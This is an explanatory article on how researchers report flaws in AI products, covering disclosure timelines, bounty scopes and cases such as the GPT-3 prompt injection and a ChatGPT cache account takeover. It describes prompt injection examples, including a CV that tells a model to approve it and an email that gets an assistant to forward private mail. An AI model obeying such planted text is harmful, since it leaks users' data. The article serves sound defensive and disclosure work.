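# How security researchers report vulnerabilities in AI products, and why fixes have been slow

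## What is an AI vulnerability, and how does a report normally reach the developer?

An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as keeping one user's data from another. Vulnerabilities are a type of flaw. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety, security or usage policy, whether or not anyone attacks the system. For example, a chatbot has a flaw if it gives dangerous medical advice to someone who asked in good faith.

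The vocabulary is not settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, also uses "flaw" as the broadest term. But it defines both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as conditions that may lead to an incident, and the main difference is that security professionals use the first word and safety engineers use the second. Company security teams tend to use "vulnerability" more narrowly. OpenAI (2025) limits its policy on CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, to technical problems that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A researcher can easily report a problem that meets the broader definition of a vulnerability but not the company's.

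### Software bugs, prompt injection and unwanted output

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of strangers' conversations. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced the problem to redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user data over shared connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it even if that request came from another user. A server change OpenAI made that morning sharply increased cancellations. The bug may also have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

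This was an ordinary software bug in an AI product and did not involve the language model. As is usual for such bugs, OpenAI took the service offline and sent a patch to the library's maintainers, who released a fix.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. This is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and the material it has to work on as one piece of text. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads for a user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model approves it.

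David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the post in December 2025 to warn security staff against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the user types as data, never as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour their own instructions, mark outside text as data or scan for attacks, but David C thinks it very possible that none of this will ever stop prompt injection completely. He advises limiting the damage, for instance by giving a model that reads strangers' emails no access to powerful tools.

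Unwanted output is different again. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse, such as malicious code. A false answer needs no attacker at all. OpenAI excluded both from its early bug bounty, on the ground that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. (Since March 2026 OpenAI (2026) has run a separate bounty for some safety issues.)

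The behaviour behind a jailbreak comes out of training, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. A new filter or more training may stop one phrasing and miss the next. With prompt injection, it can also be unclear who should fix the problem, because one company trains the model, another connects it to email or a code editor, and each can argue that the other should act. Longpre and colleagues point out that Anthropic's model, Claude, reaches people through Anthropic's website and programming interface, and inside other firms' products, such as the code editor Cursor.

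The categories overlap in practice. Even under OpenAI's early rules, a problem with prompts and responses could count if it had a directly verifiable security impact on a service that the bounty covered. So a researcher who wants the security team's attention has to show a security impact, such as private data leaving the system, and not just a strange answer.

### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the remedy. According to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, the centre has passed reports to vendors and published notes on them since 1988. Most reports to AI companies can go directly to the developer, as the imagined one below does.

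Suppose a researcher finds that an AI assistant connected to a user's mailbox follows instructions hidden in an incoming email and forwards one of the user's private messages to the attacker. She repeats the attack between two of her own accounts, because bounty rules such as OpenAI's forbid accessing other people's data, and records each step.

Next, the researcher needs to know where to send the report. The company may have posted a contact in security.txt, a small text file at a fixed place on its website. *RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) set out the format because many researchers who found vulnerabilities had no channel for reporting them. Every file must contain a contact and an expiry date, and it can also include an encryption key or a link to the company's disclosure policy. OpenAI's file has an email address and a link to Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for companies,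 but it lacks the required expiry date. Anthropic's file has an expiry date and a link to a form on HackerOne, which is also a bounty platform.

The policy link lets her read what she is agreeing to. A vulnerability disclosure policy states publicly how to report a vulnerability and what the company promises in return, but it offers no payment. Companies often promise safe harbour, which means they will not sue researchers who follow the rules, ban them or report them to the authorities. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that also pays for valid reports. Both have a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw for which the company accepts or pays for reports.

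Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for which flaw. Reporting forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one from MITRE, an American research nonprofit. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, yet most forms have a field only for the model's name.

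The next step is triage, an initial review that determines whether a report is valid, how severe it is and who receives it. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and may ask questions. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, HackerOne's staff can make the first check for companies that buy the service, and the company then reviews the report and its severity. HackerOne automatically closes a report that waits more than 30 days for information requested from the researcher.

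Severity affects how soon engineers look at the problem and usually how much the researcher earns. Under its early rules, OpenAI started from Bugcrowd's standard rating scale but could change the rating at its sole discretion, with an explanation for any downgrade. In the mailbox case, the rating might depend heavily on whether the victim has to click on anything. Even after a Google security engineer accepts a report and files a bug with the product team, a panel can decide two or three weeks later that the report is out of scope, is a duplicate, or describes intended behavior.

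If the mailbox report gets through these steps, engineers prepare a fix, which might require the user's confirmation before the assistant sends anything. The company can install that change on its own servers, but software on customers' machines stays vulnerable until each customer updates it. The researcher may be able to retest the product. The company then gives money or public credit, normally only to the first person to report the problem. Anthropic, for example, pays for the first report of a problem if its staff can reproduce it, and pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

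A CVE would let users and defenders track the vulnerability under one name, but the mailbox researcher would probably not get one. OpenAI has the authority to assign CVEs for its own products, but it generally does so only for software it distributes, not for problems on its servers. Its policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (a model's false statements). A serious vulnerability in a hosted chatbot can therefore exist and later be fixed without an entry in the public CVE list.

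### Who decides when the public hears

A researcher can publish everything immediately (full disclosure), or tell the developer privately and publish after a fix or an agreed deadline (coordinated disclosure). *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010) sets out the case for each. Private notice gives the developer time to patch the bug before attackers learn the details. Immediate publication puts pressure on the developer and lets users protect themselves against a bug that criminals may already be exploiting.

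Most people then called the private route "responsible disclosure". Evans and colleagues on Google's security team objected to the name because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, and because vendors increasingly used it to delay fixes, sometimes for years. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical bugs in widely used software.

The customary 90 days comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's own software and other companies'. Project Zero (2019) explained that it chose a deadline because Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. By July 2025, vendors had missed the deadline for only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities. A lone researcher would probably not get the same results. Project Zero has Google's name behind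 it, and the team acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline.

Project Zero's argument that publishing an unfixed bug rarely endangers users applies poorly to AI, because the working part of a jailbreak or a prompt injection may be a paragraph of text that anybody can copy. Project Zero reasoned that its reports typically describe one link in a chain of exploits, so an attacker would still have a lot of work to do. It also observed that attackers who wait for published bugs prefer those that need little further work, such as design flaws.

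The 90-day deadline is now shrinking because of AI. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish a bug's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix existed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Vendors who patched in time used to get another 30 days before publication. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret gives less protection than it did. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand recalls reporting a critical bug in an online shop in April 2026 and learning that ten people had already reported it, all within six weeks.

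Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) lists vendors' objections to a harsh deadline. The deadline could make them fix the bugs Project Zero reports before more serious ones, and vendors who could not meet it might stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins says he expects maintainers to burn out.

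Anthropic is making a similar change. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, vendors will, from January 2027, get 30 days for serious bugs and 45 days for the rest, and a report that goes unanswered for 15 days will go to an outside coordinator. The policy covers bugs Anthropic finds in other people's software and generally does not apply to reports about Anthropic's own products.

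No such deadline binds a company that receives a report, and a bounty's rules may stop the researcher from setting one. OpenAI's early rules required researchers to keep quiet until the company authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Its 2025 CVE policy doesn't specify a number of days. OpenAI asks researchers to keep quiet while it works on a fix, and offers to agree a disclosure date once it has a solution or a "sufficient mitigation" in place.

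### What the status labels mean

A company that closes a report gives it a status. The status affects the researcher's pay and standing, and often whether anyone looks at the flaw again. Different platforms use different names for these statuses.

| Label | Meaning | Effect on the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, or "resolved" | The company has changed the product and the reported attack no longer works | Usually payment or credit; 7 reputation points on HackerOne |
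| Mitigated | A change makes the attack harder or less harmful but leaves its cause in place | Depends on whether the company counts this as a fix |
| Won't fix, "informative" or "informational" | The report is accurate, but the company plans no change | No change in reputation on HackerOne |
| Duplicate | The company already knew of the problem, or one fix covers several reports | Usually no payment; points depend on the original report |
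| Not applicable | The report does not show a valid problem, or does not concern this product | Loss of 5 points on HackerOne |
| Out of scope | The programme's rules exclude the product or the kind of flaw, however real it is | Usually no payment |

Bugcrowd dropped the label "won't fix" because it caused confusion. *The Informational Revolution*, Bugcrowd's post on the change, explains that the label covered reports that were technically true but irrelevant in context, already mitigated, or a risk the customer had decided to accept. The replacement, "informational", sounds more neutral but is just as broad. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* defines it as a reproducible problem that the company will not fix, and treats "out of scope" as a separate kind of rejection. HackerOne's "informative" often covers both, so a researcher who gets that label may not know whether the company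 considered the risk and accepted it or does not handle that kind of flaw. When a vendor declines to fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the details, reasoning that a bug the vendor does not treat as a security problem needs no secrecy.

Some of the other labels are also harder to apply to AI reports. Models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so a triager who tries an attack only once may fail to reproduce it and close a valid report as not applicable. Two different attacks can also exploit the same weakness in a model, and a company can then label the later one a duplicate.

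"Fixed" is probably the hardest label to define. On HackerOne it means that nobody can reproduce the vulnerability anymore, and a researcher who gets around the fix has to file a new report. That definition works well enough for the redis-py bug. For a prompt injection, a filter that blocks the exact text in the report would meet it, although David C warns that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase the text. Even with conventional software, Help Net Security reports, Project Zero often went back and forth with a vendor several times before they agreed on whether a bug was fixed. Under its new policy, the team will still track whether a bug is fixed, but this will no longer affect when it publishes.

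## How were AI flaws reported before bug bounties covered them?

Before OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, a researcher who found a flaw in an AI model rarely had an obvious place to report it. Many software companies already paid for security bugs, but their programmes might not accept a flaw in a model. Researchers emailed the company, wrote to contacts there, or published their findings.

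The results depended a lot on the type of flaw. In March 2023, OpenAI answered an email about an ordinary web bug within eight minutes and fixed the bug in under two hours. In May 2022, it had acknowledged an email about prompt injection almost as quickly, but the flaw was still unfixed when other people publicised it that September.

### Audits of face-analysis software

One of the earliest cases was Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that found bias in commercial software for classifying the gender of faces in photographs. The accuracy of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++, differed by gender and skin tone. This was a flaw but not a vulnerability, because the software failed on ordinary photographs with no attacker involved.

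The auditors disclosed their results through a structured procedure and publicly named the companies. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined how the companies had responded by retesting the products in August 2018 on the same photographs, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit.

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points depending on the company, so at least one product must have misclassified more than 30% of them before. Across the whole benchmark, error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

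Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and both did much worse than the companies it had named. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, although their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%.

This is fairly good evidence that the audit made a difference, but the comparison is incomplete. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos on the benchmark during the first audit, so it's unclear how much they improved over the same months without public pressure. The three named companies received both a private notice and bad publicity, so the study doesn't show whether a private notice alone would have been enough.

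Another limit of audits is that companies may fix the exact thing an auditor measures and leave similar problems alone. *Saving Face* (2020), a later paper on face-recognition audits, compared several face-analysis tasks and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification. That was the task on which auditors had publicly tested both companies, and both had released updates after the results came out.

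### Hidden characters in text

In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at the University of Cambridge reported a flaw in language systems that an attacker could exploit. Computers store text as codes, and a reader sees only the result on the screen. Unicode, the standard that defines these codes, includes invisible characters, letters that look identical to other letters, and control characters that reorder or delete the text around them. An attacker can use these characters to write a sentence that looks normal to a person but gives a language system a very different input.

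The paper *Bad Characters* describes the attack, which worked to some extent on every model the researchers tested, including commercial translation and content-moderation services from Google and Microsoft. The attack cut the performance of an IBM toxic-content classifier by up to 75%, so someone could use it to get hate speech past a filter.

Researchers who had broken companies' models with hidden characters in text notified contacts at those companies. Boucher (2024) explains in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that they didn't try the bug bounties because a flaw in a machine-learning system seemed unlikely to be in scope. As defences, they proposed cleaning up the hidden characters before the text reached the model, or turning the text into an image and having software read it back, as it would read a scanned page.

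More than two years later, the companies had changed virtually nothing. The exception was Google, which appeared to have made Google Translate resistant to look-alike letters and invisible characters, though not to the characters that reorder text. Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the researchers' laboratory, had reported in 2022 that Microsoft was also working on a fix, but Boucher later credited only Google with a change.

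The lack of action is striking because defences were available. In the researchers' translation tests, the image method stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most that used look-alike letters, but it lowered the translation quality score on normal text by 6.2%. Removing invisible characters would be much simpler in products that don't need them.

The same group had a very different experience reporting a closely related attack, Trojan Source. The attack used the same kinds of characters to make a program's source code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer read it differently. The researchers first told 13 organisations that make programming tools, and the number grew to 19 after they asked CERT/CC for help in September 2021. They had agreed a publication date with the recipients and released the details on 1 November, 99 days into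 the process.

Most of the development teams acted. Three code-hosting sites, including GitHub, added defences, as did four code editors and several compilers, the programs that turn source code into working software. Nine of the first 13 organisations had bug bounties, and five of those nine paid a total of $11,232, two of them after first declining. The researchers also obtained two CVEs and noticed that recipients were more attentive once the CVE numbers appeared in the email threads.

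Some recipients still refused to make changes. Oracle, which maintains the programming language Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" and argued that code review tools should catch the trick. Because either a programming language or a code editor can block the attack, the maintainers of each could leave the work to the other.

Boucher suggests several reasons why the language companies did less:

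- Retraining a large model takes time and costs money.
- People who build operating systems expect to ship patches quickly, and data scientists have a different culture.
- Customers and developers have different expectations of how dependable a language model should be.
- Journalists gave Trojan Source far more coverage.
- The technology and its market were less mature.

He also thinks that security teams and machine-learning teams, even inside one company, each tended to expect the other to fix the problem.

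Light Blue Touchpaper describes the two disclosures as a natural experiment, but the comparison was not very clean. The researchers sent the first report to only four suppliers of language systems, through individual contacts. The toolmakers, who received the second, had CERT/CC's shared message board, public identifiers, a release date and, in some cases, a bounty programme with staff assigned to answer reports. Some of the difference in results may come from how the researchers reported the attacks, and not from any special difficulty in fixing language models.

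### A vulnerability note with no vendors

CERT/CC could help with Trojan Source because there were specific products to fix and people to contact. It had already tried to describe a much more general flaw in machine learning in note VU#425163, published on 19 March 2020.

The note covers neural networks that sort inputs into categories and are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on a set of examples. An attacker can change an input slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, and make the network give it a completely different label.

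CERT/CC gave three examples of what this could mean in practice. An attacker could alter an audio clip so that speech-recognition software transcribed it as a sentence of the attacker's choice. Someone could wear specially made glasses to make a face-recognition system identify them as another person. In March 2019, researchers had shown on a closed course that stickers on the road could make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes.

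CERT/CC's note could not identify the affected products or an available fix, the details that make a vulnerability note most useful. CERT/CC placed the vulnerability in the algorithm itself, so it notified no vendors and listed none. It also observed that companies tend not to disclose which machine-learning algorithms they use, which made it hard for customers to tell whether a product was affected. The note's severity score was 0, and the fields for calculating a base score were blank.

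CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add manipulated examples to the training data, together with ordinary security measures around the model. Adversarial training makes an attack significantly harder but doesn't guarantee the model is safe. Some other proposed defences, such as processing the input before it reaches the model, fail when the attacker knows about them.

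The note was a warning to everyone who used the technology, so no particular company had to respond to it. Three of its four writers soon returned to how the existing system could handle such flaws. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) used a thought experiment in which machine learning flaws receive CVEs like other vulnerabilities. OpenAI's current policy, at least, does not extend CVEs that far.

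### Twitter's week-long bias bounty

In 2021, Twitter tried paying outsiders to find flaws in the model that cropped photographs in people's timelines. The model chose each crop by predicting which part of the image viewers would look at first. Users had complained in October 2020 that it did not treat everyone equally. Twitter tested the model, confirmed the complaint, published its analysis and code, and in May 2021 began showing photographs of standard proportions uncropped on its mobile app.

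The contest ran on HackerOne from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Twitter (2021) described it as the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. Participants received the model and the cropping code, so they could run as many tests as they liked on their own computers. Most people who report a flaw in a commercial AI product can only submit inputs and examine the outputs.

Entrants had to show a harm and explain why it mattered, and judges scored them with a rubric that gave different types of harm different points. Twitter found the rubric the hardest part to design, because it had to be specific enough to compare entries but still leave room for problems nobody at the company had thought of. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021).

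The winner altered faces, measured how the model's predictions changed, and found that it favoured people who looked slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned. The runner-up team, HALT AI, found that the model sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, as The Next Web (2021) reported. Roya Pakzad, who came third, showed that it favoured Latin script over Arabic in images with text. Another entrant found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin.

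These reports did not lead to a patch for each problem. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* concluded that the biases seemed to be embedded in the model and often came from its training data, which recorded people's eye movements as they looked at pictures. Twitter was already phasing out this kind of cropping, and it decided to use the contest's rubric to assess the risks of other models.

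The contest was useful, but it did not create a permanent way to report this type of flaw. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and warned that it would mark any bias report sent to the security bounty "not applicable" and close it. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the company's openness but said the experiment fell far short of addressing the harms of algorithmic bias.

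### Prompt injection, from private emails to public posts

On 3 May 2022, Preamble, a start-up that sells AI security products, emailed OpenAI about a weakness in GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI then offered to other companies for use in their products. Preamble had found the weakness, now called prompt injection, while testing GPT-3 on classification tasks, where the model sorts text into categories.

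Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) gives a timeline of the disclosure. OpenAI confirmed within 30 minutes that it had received the report. Preamble sent more examples on 4 May and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. The timeline lists no later reply from OpenAI.

People who had no part in that exchange made the flaw widely known. On 12 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which malicious text made GPT-3 ignore its earlier instructions. The programmer Simon Willison quickly followed with a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which compared the problem to SQL injection and showed that an attacker could also make the model reveal its prompt.

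That same week, Twitter users took control of an automated account that used GPT-3 to post about remote jobs. They made it publish text of their choosing and reveal its instructions. One entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes Goodside's tweet, Willison's post and press coverage of the account.

Preamble published its own account on 22 September, ten days after Goodside's tweet and 142 days after its first email. If it had used the customary 90-day deadline, it would have published on 1 August, about six weeks before Goodside did.

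It is debatable whether the months of silence did any good. Preamble acknowledges in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* (2025) that the vulnerability in GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix and still existed when it went viral months later. Meanwhile, other companies were building products on GPT-3. They could not change the model, but with a warning they could have limited what it could do in their products.

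Publication also did harm, because pranksters were using the method within days. The damage was mostly embarrassment, since the bot could only post tweets. Deciding whether to publish would be much harder if the flaw were in an assistant that can read private email.

Preamble has a commercial interest in getting credit for discovering prompt injection. It lists its disclosure timeline among its promotional material as context for "early discovery claims". Its chief executive, Jon Cefalu, also thanked the newsletter Latent Space in a comment there for crediting the start-up with the discovery.

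Preamble's account has some outside support. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, a post for the security company NCC Group, Selvi (2022) credits Cefalu with first reporting the vulnerability to OpenAI and Goodside with releasing it publicly. But Selvi was writing in December, after Preamble had published its timeline, and may have relied on that timeline. The dates of the emails are probably right, since OpenAI could check them against its own records. It is much harder to establish that nobody else had noticed the problem before May 2022.

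### Account takeovers in March 2023

OpenAI handled a conventional vulnerability much faster the following spring. During the week of the redis-py outage, Gal Nagli, a security researcher who often took part in bug bounties, found a way to take over other people's ChatGPT accounts.

Nagli's attack exploited a cache, a set of servers that keep copies of files so that websites load faster. A cache should store only content that is the same for everyone, such as the stylesheet that controls how a page looks. Nagli found that a specially made link could cause ChatGPT's cache to treat a private response as a stylesheet. If a logged-in user clicked the link, the cache saved a response containing that user's access token, a code that proves the user's identity to the server. The attacker could then collect the token and use it to read the victim's conversations and billing information.

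OpenAI had no bounty, but it did have an email address for disclosures. Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI quickly fixed account takeover bugs in ChatGPT*, reproduces the timeline that Nagli posted on 24 March:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:54 | Nagli emails OpenAI |
| 20:02 | OpenAI replies |
| 20:40 | OpenAI makes its first attempt at a fix |
| 21:31 | OpenAI puts a fix into the live service |

The whole process took 97 minutes. The Hacker News (2023) took the speed as a sign of how severe the bug was.

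The fix was incomplete. OpenAI had added a rule to stop the cache from storing responses from the address in Nagli's report. A couple of hours after Nagli announced the fix on Twitter, Ayoub Fathi and other researchers told him that they could get around the rule. Nagli, who wrote that this did not surprise him, contacted OpenAI again.

Fathi first used a different part of ChatGPT's programming interface to get the titles of a user's conversations. He then found a way around the fix for the original account takeover and discovered that the same weakness affected all of ChatGPT's programming interfaces. Arghire reports in *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT* that Fathi worked with OpenAI's team until they had dealt with all the issues. On 25 March, Fathi announced that OpenAI had confirmed a complete fix.

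OpenAI paid neither researcher because it had no bounty programme. Nagli had said on Twitter that he would help the company catch such problems if it started a paid one. Unpaid reporting worked well this time, but it relied on skilled people willing to work for free, and on Fathi checking a fix that OpenAI had already deployed.

Preamble and Nagli both emailed OpenAI, and it answered both promptly. The main difference was that its engineers could change cache settings in an evening, test the result and correct it when somebody found a gap, but they had no equivalent setting to change for prompt injection.

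Other things had also changed between the two reports. By March 2023, OpenAI was dealing with a public data leak, and a bug that let strangers take over accounts was an obvious emergency. The Gender Shades audit also shows that companies can sometimes improve a model within months, at least when they can measure the error and the public knows about it. Still, the cases suggest that a quick reply to an email was very weak evidence that the company could fix a flaw in its model.

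OpenAI's bug bounty, launched on 11 April 2023, would probably have paid Nagli and Fathi. It might well have paid nothing for Preamble's report, because its rules put problems with the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope", according to SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*.

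## What did bug bounties change, and what do they still refuse to pay for?

Bug bounties gave researchers payment and written rules for reporting vulnerabilities in AI products. The public programmes of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic pay for many kinds of attack that put other people's data at risk. They generally pay nothing for a jailbreak, however harmful the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but only from researchers admitted to their private programmes who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

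### OpenAI

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, offering $200 for minor problems and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). Bugcrowd managed the reports and payments.

OpenAI's bug bounty excluded model safety problems, with warnings in capital letters before and after the exclusion telling readers not to skim it. These problems included getting the model to say bad things to the user, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. The bounty also excluded running Python code in ChatGPT's sandbox, a closed environment meant for that purpose. OpenAI asked people to report model problems on a separate form, for which it paid nothing, although it said it might reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases".

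Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium defended these limits in an interview with SiliconANGLE (2023). She said a company could leave a problem out of its bounty and still work on it internally, and that a narrow scope often helps the company follow up on every report it accepts.

OpenAI had paid for 209 submissions by March 2025, about nine a month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). That month it raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025) reported. Few researchers could expect anything near the new maximum. A promotion that ran until the end of April paid $400 to $13,000 for bugs that let users reach data they had no permission to see.

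On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause real harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Much of the programme concerns agents, AI systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web. OpenAI pays if an attacker's text can hijack someone else's agent and make it leak private information or do something harmful, as long as the attack works at least 50% of the time. The programme also accepts reports of leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and of ways to evade account bans or anti-bot controls.

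The 50% rule gives OpenAI's staff a clear test, but it leaves out some attacks that a criminal would find useful. If an attack works 30% of the time, someone who tries it on 1,000 people can expect about 300 successes.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top payment is for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that recommend clear steps for dealing with them. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. It used a similar test in 2023 to exclude model safety altogether.

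OpenAI raised its security rewards again on 2 November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical vulnerabilities more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000.

The $172,000 figure is a smaller change than it looks, because exceptional findings could already earn $100,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI multiplies that amount by 1.30 if the vulnerability is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is very good, and adds a bonus for researchers in the top tier of its loyalty scheme.

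The increase matters more for ordinary critical bugs. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives an example from OpenAI in which the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure seems to include every available bonus, and without them the reward would be about $30,000. Gal Nagli reported a similar vulnerability for free in March 2023.

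Punto Informatico considers OpenAI's earlier payouts rather low compared with its competitors'. It points out that researchers at Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a vulnerability that let an attacker read private chats.

### Google

Google began paying for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023, as part of an existing programme for abuse of its services. It published a table that sorted attacks by effect. Google would pay for a prompt injection that was invisible to the victim and changed their account, but not for a jailbreak in the researcher's own session. Extracting a model's training data qualified if the data was sensitive and not public. Model theft qualified only if the attacker obtained a confidential model's exact architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

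In the first year, researchers sent more than 140 reports about these products and earned more than $50,000, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate in Google's other programmes.

Researchers kept asking Google to include jailbreaks in its bug bounty. Google replied that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who tries it, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a problem, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have an infinite number of them. Google did not promise to widen the scope, but it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

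Google's dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program followed on 6 October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced that Google had by then paid over $430,000 for AI-related problems. Most of that money probably came from an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is roughly $5,700 per report, against about $360 in the open programme's first year. Google chose the participants in Tokyo, so the comparison is weak evidence of what an ordinary researcher could earn.

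Under Google's 2025 rules, the highest base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini or Gmail. A similar attack on a less prominent product earns up to $15,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Stealing sensitive data from either kind of product earns up to $15,000. Multipliers can raise the total for one report to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

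Google pays for reports of attacks that use prompt injection against somebody else, although both articles list "prompt injections" among the exclusions. NoypiGeeks reports two of Google's own examples, in which an attack makes a Google Home device unlock the victim's front door or makes an AI send a summary of the victim's emails to a stranger. The exclusion covers people who use prompts to change what a model tells them. Google wants those reports sent through each product's feedback button because it records the model's version and the context of the conversation.

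### Microsoft and Meta

On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024), Microsoft's Andrew Paverd said that any bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug. Microsoft had published one before it launched its AI bounty. In August 2023, its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced ratings that outside researchers and Microsoft's engineers could both use to discuss a report's impact.

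The current version rates a prompt injection by what the attacker can do with it. Microsoft considers it Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the victim clicking on anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to Important. Harmful or offensive content has no severity rating. Microsoft only decides whether such a report is in scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the model's answer is and whether the information is already available.

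Microsoft's AI bug bounty opened on 12 October 2023 with a maximum reward of $15,000, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft’s new AI bug bounty program has rewards up to $15k*. It covered Bing's AI features, which Microsoft had first asked invited researchers to test (Microsoft, 2023). The programme now covers the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In February 2025, Microsoft added rewards of up to $5,000 for moderate-severity vulnerabilities, according to its *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025).

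Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* today pays up to $30,000, but only for conventional attacks such as code injection. The standard maximum for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, is $8,000, even when the severity is Critical. A report that fits several categories receives the highest award, so one that involves data theft might earn $12,000 as "information disclosure". An incomplete report earns a tenth of the normal amount.

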